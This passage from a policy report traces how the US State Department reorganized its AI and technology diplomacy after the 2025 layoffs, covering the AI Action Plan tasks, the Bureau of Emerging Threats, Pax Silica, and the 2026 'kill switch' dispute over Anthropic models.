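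Part of the dispute was over the word "otherwise". The government argued that it made every verb in the list a form of giving notice, so the ban covered only layoffs announced during the shutdown. The unions argued that the ban also covered older layoffs that agencies had not finished carrying out. Illston agreed with the unions and issued a preliminary injunction on December 17, according to FedScoop's *U.S. judge orders rescission of RIFs*. She also ordered agencies to reinstate people whose jobs had ended between October 1 and November 12, which excluded civil servants who had left in September.

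Even the Foreign Service officers only had their layoffs delayed. The Justice Department told the unions that the State Department would withdraw the layoff notices, but the State Department then declined to. In January, Illston clarified that her injunction covered the December notices, not the original July ones, Government Executive reported. On May 5, 2026, the department dismissed more than 200 members of the Foreign Service, according to their union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA, 2026). About 20 civil servants lost their jobs the same day, said the American Federation of Government Employees, which was still seeking reinstatement for its members.

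A later settlement did not change this. In September 2026 the unions and the Justice Department settled their dispute over layoffs during the shutdown, according to Law360's *Unions, Feds Settle Suit Over Gov't Shutdown Layoffs*. People's World's *Federal worker unions get shutdown settlement win over Trump* (2026) reported that the agreement cancelled 4,200 layoffs, but it did not list the State Department among the departments.

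Proposals in Congress have focused on the Foreign Service. AFSA backed the Protecting America's Diplomatic Workforce Act, which would restore earlier rules for layoffs. *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Democrats promoted a bill in July 2026 to let ousted Foreign Service officers rejoin without retaking the entrance test. That exemption would not help S/TECH's five civil servants.

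By October 2026 the department was recruiting mid-career diplomats through a new pilot program. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs* that the department's laid-off employees had had little success in the hiring process. No public account identifies an S/TECH employee who lost a job in July 2025 and got it back.

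## Who has handled AI diplomacy since

### New tasks from the White House

On July 23, 2025, twelve days after the State Department's layoffs, the White House published two documents that gave the department new work on AI. The AI Action Plan set out the administration's national AI strategy, and Executive Order 14320 created a program to export "full-stack" American AI packages, which include chips, data centers, models, security measures and applications.

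The international part of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, names the State Department in four actions. The White House's export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), adds eight more tasks.

| Task for the State Department | Document | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Help arrange deals for the export packages that Commerce selects | Action Plan | Commerce |
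| Argue for American approaches to AI in international governance and standards bodies | Action Plan | State and Commerce |
| Develop and share ways to protect technology, including in universities and basic research | Action Plan | Commerce and State |
| Write a technology diplomacy plan for a global AI alliance, so that key allies adopt matching export controls | Action Plan | State |
| Advise on setting up the export program and choosing packages | Export order | Commerce |
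| Chair the group that coordinates federal financing for the packages | Export order | State |
| Develop and carry out one federal strategy for exporting American AI and standards | Export order | State |
| Align technical, financial and diplomatic resources behind the packages | Export order | State |
| Coordinate American participation in multilateral initiatives and country partnerships on AI deployment and exports | Export order | State |
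| Help partner countries create rules, data and infrastructure that suit American AI | Export order | State |
| Analyze trade barriers and foreign regulations that hurt American products | Export order | State |
| Work with the Small Business Administration on investment in small American AI companies | Export order | State |

Commerce decides which packages the government will support, and State coordinates the financing and diplomacy. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, the financing group, brings together agencies that can offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

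The division of responsibility between agencies is less clear for export controls. State leads the plan to persuade allies to adopt them, but Commerce and Defense lead a separate action, which does not mention State, to ensure they do.

Neither document assigns any of this work to a particular office within State. Analysts at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy research group, warned that cutting the department's technology diplomacy staff could undercut parts of the plan's international strategy.

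### How the new tasks compare with S/TECH's work

The export strategy and the plan for an AI alliance continue some of S/TECH's work, but with the narrower goals of selling American AI and keeping advanced technology from adversaries. The State Department had described S/TECH's mission as ensuring the United States carried out an international strategy that strengthened its competitive advantages in critical technologies. S/TECH also led the planning of technology diplomacy.

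The purpose of working with other governments changed more. S/TECH had helped brief 90 countries on AI shortly before a UN resolution on safe AI. In the Action Plan, the White House still supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It listed the G7 among the bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks. American diplomats had helped negotiate the G7's code for AI developers less than two years earlier.

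No office is visibly responsible for talks with China about the risks of AI, like those S/TECH's Seth Center had jointly led in Geneva, and neither document assigns them to State. ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported that AI was expected to be a key topic when Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, but it is unclear which State Department office, if any, prepared for that discussion.

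Biosecurity has a similar gap. The Action Plan calls for work with allies on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone build a dangerous pathogen, but the plan does not name an agency to lead that diplomacy. S/TECH had covered biotechnology.

### What remained of CDP

Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2025 that the department had broken up CDP largely as it had told Congress it would, moving its cybersecurity unit and many of its digital freedom staff out of the bureau.

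The department also split CDP's strategy, programs and communications office. The strategy and communications team moved to the economic under secretary's personal staff, while CDP kept the team that managed foreign cyber aid. It also kept the unit for internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy. One person familiar with the changes called the bureau "effectively dismantled".

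That description now looks too strong. By April 2026, CDP had an Office of Emerging and Critical Technology Policy, according to a job notice on USAJOBS. The office "formulates and coordinates" foreign policy on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, and information and communication technologies. The first three were S/TECH's main subjects, so this is the best evidence that its functions reached CDP. On paper, the new office has a stronger role in making policy than S/TECH, which the department had said only "helps" coordinate policy. But the new office is in a bureau that answers to an under secretary, while S/TECH was part of the Secretary's office.

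The notice advertised a Civil Service job for an AI policy officer, who would handle incoming requests, write briefings and represent the department to other agencies and outside organizations. Applicants needed experience in AI diplomacy and had to be able to get a top secret clearance. The job was open mainly to current department employees, and well-qualified employees facing layoffs could get priority. Nine months after dismissing all five of S/TECH's civil servants, the department was looking for someone to do very similar work. It is not known whether it filled the job or how many people work in the office.

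CDP's leadership also changed. Anjana Modi is the bureau's acting principal deputy assistant secretary, according to International Telecoms Week. She is a career Foreign Service officer who previously worked on sanctions and terrorist financing in the department's economic bureau.

In May 2025 the department promised a deputy assistant secretary for critical and emerging technologies, but it is unclear whether it ever appointed one. The job notice does not mention the post. There is also no confirmed successor to Center as envoy for technology or AI. In 2026, Jacob Helberg, the economic under secretary, spoke for the department on AI more often than any other official.

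### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

Rubio announced the Bureau of Emerging Threats in April 2025, but the department did not formally launch it until March 23, 2026. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* reported that officials had previously given few details about its purpose. They said its main concerns were threats from Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist organizations.

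Anny Vu, a career diplomat, leads the bureau and reports to Thomas DiNanno, the arms control under secretary, according to Computer Weekly. JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* reported that Vu had recently been chargé d'affaires (the diplomat who runs an embassy when it has no ambassador) in Beijing.

Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) names the bureau's five offices:

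- Office of Cybersecurity
- Office of Critical Infrastructure Security
- Office of Disruptive Technology
- Office of Space Security
- Office of Threat Assessment

The Office of Disruptive Technology is the office most likely to handle AI. Tommy Pigott, a department spokesperson, said the bureau would address "the misuse of disruptive technology like AI and quantum". At the launch, officials did not publicly explain how the office would divide AI and quantum with CDP's technology policy office, which also covers both. A week later, Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) reported a former cyber diplomat's concern that the bureau might conflict with the existing structure.

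The dividing line is probably between AI as a product and AI as a weapon. That distinction works for an export deal or a cyberattack by a hostile state, but it is harder to apply to a powerful American model that other countries want to buy and criminals could also use. The department faced this problem within three months of the launch.

### Helberg and Pax Silica

Helberg's main project is Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and models. He launched it on December 12, 2025, with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterward.

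The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to shared prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and calls trustworthy AI systems essential to their security. But the initiative is mostly about access to materials and technology. Its stated aims include reducing "coercive dependencies", a phrase the Asia Society read as a reference to China.

Pax Silica grew quickly. The Tribune reported that India joined in February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In June, the department brought more countries together in Washington, where 35 signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

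By August, roughly two dozen countries had joined. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, described a draft department letter, first reported by Reuters, warning the 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese AI groupings. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. Members would have access to shared AI investment opportunities, but a country that also joined China's group would lose its place. At the time, only Kazakhstan belonged to both. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter in that form.

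On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed another declaration in San Francisco, at a meeting Helberg convened. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

Pax Silica's funding is less certain than its diplomacy. In March, the department said it intended to put $250 million in foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, found no records showing how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August, the department invited bids for an AI system to verify cargo shipments, starting in Panama. It offered up to $50 million and gave applicants eight days to respond. By mid-November, the outlet had been unable to confirm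 a winner.

Pax Silica shows that the department could still build a large AI coalition after losing many of its technology specialists. But signing declarations takes less technical knowledge than running a cargo system or agreeing on security standards, and the cargo and standards projects have yet to produce public results. It is also unclear how much of the work Helberg's own staff did and how much CDP or other bureaus did.

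### The "kill switch" cable

On June 12, 2026, the administration blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access worldwide in response. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but some foreign politicians took the episode as proof that Washington could cut off American technology whenever it wanted. Christophe Grudler, a European lawmaker, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies.

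Rubio sent a cable with talking points to American diplomats around the world on July 16, according to *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He argued in the cable that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, was not a kill switch. He also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as rules that require American companies to keep data in a particular country, and to present efforts to build rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

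The cable went out in Rubio's name, and it is not known which office drafted it, but Helberg made the public case. When Reuters asked about the cable, the White House referred it to the State Department, which pointed to an editorial in which Helberg called attempts to replace American technology "backward and counterproductive". On the day of the cable, Helberg also defended the ban itself, saying it was meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

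The department could therefore still send its embassies a common message on AI, although the cable came almost five weeks after the ban. Other countries were hard to persuade, because Helberg was asking them to rely on American AI while defending a decision that had just interrupted their access to it. A separate technology envoy would have faced the same problem, because the policy caused it, not the department's structure.

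### AI in international organizations

The Bureau of International Organization Affairs runs the American missions to the UN and other multilateral agencies. It also contributes to the country's positions on AI. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a senior official there told staff in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and positions, and that the department extended the order to all its official communications in October.

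American representatives took part in a UN Security Council meeting on AI that September. It is unclear who supplied the technical advice behind their position. CDP's remaining staff work on internet governance and technical standards, so they are probably involved in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. Under the Action Plan, State shares the lead in this area with Commerce.

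Little evidence is available on how well the department does this work. Unlike Pax Silica, it has no single public leader, and much of it is negotiating the wording of standards and resolutions, which gets little press coverage. It is also the kind of work where long experience matters most, and CDP lost five people from its small bilateral and regional team in July 2025.

### Commercial strategy and scattered expertise

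The new structure has clear advantages for exports and supply chains. Pax Silica covers minerals, energy, factories and investment as well as AI, and the economic under secretary already oversees much of the department's work on these subjects. S/TECH did not have such broad authority. Helberg also has the rank to negotiate with ministers and settle disputes among the bureaus below him. These advantages support the department's argument for combining technology policy with trade, at least if the main goal is to sell American AI and reduce dependence on China.

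There is also a reasonable security argument for the Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose staff can concentrate on hostile uses of technology without having to promote American companies. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* called Pax Silica novel but left open whether the initiative would work.

Critics say that the same arrangement scatters people who need to work together. Chris Painter, the former top cyber diplomat, told Cybersecurity Dive that other governments and companies had valued a "one-stop shop" at State. Other experts worried about separating cybersecurity specialists from the foreign aid staff they had worked with when a partner country suffered a major attack. One person familiar with the changes also objected to the new bureau's name because cyberattacks are a present danger, not an emerging one.

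A former department employee argues more broadly in *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted* that dividing CDP's work among separate teams defeats the purpose of the Cyber Diplomacy Act. According to the article, CDP competed with China by helping countries pay for alternatives to Chinese equipment, even from European suppliers such as Nokia or Ericsson, because the aim was to keep networks secure. The export order's program instead promotes American products. That could bring American companies more business, but it gives Washington less to offer a country that wants to avoid Chinese technology without depending on the United States.

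The critics' evidence is stronger on cybersecurity than on AI. CDP had a working cybersecurity team that the department moved elsewhere, while responsibility for AI was already spread across several offices before 2025. The critics also do not identify an AI negotiation that the new structure has damaged. Still, the June ban on Anthropic's models raised questions of security, trade and foreign regulation at once, and at least three parts of the department are now responsible for them.

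### The House bill

A bill that Representative Young Kim introduced in September 2025 would write much of Helberg's role into law (House of Representatives, 2025). It would create an Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, a title Helberg already uses, responsible for technology policy and innovation, along with trade, energy, critical minerals and sanctions policy. The sitting economic under secretary would take the post automatically, but later ones would need Senate approval.

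The under secretary would write a yearly strategic plan that includes international policies on emerging technologies and would promote technical standards that help American economic growth. The bill would also give the under secretary control of the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022. Current law gives that money to the Secretary of State without specifying which under secretary should manage it.

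This would make it harder for a future Secretary to move technology policy back to an independent envoy, since the under secretary would have a legal claim to the subject. It would also give economic goals priority in law, because the bill ties the under secretary's work on technology standards to American growth. The House Foreign Affairs Committee met to consider the bill on September 17, 2025, but the bill's status since then is unclear. Helberg's authority over AI does not depend on it, because the department had already placed CDP under the economic under secretary in its own reorganization.
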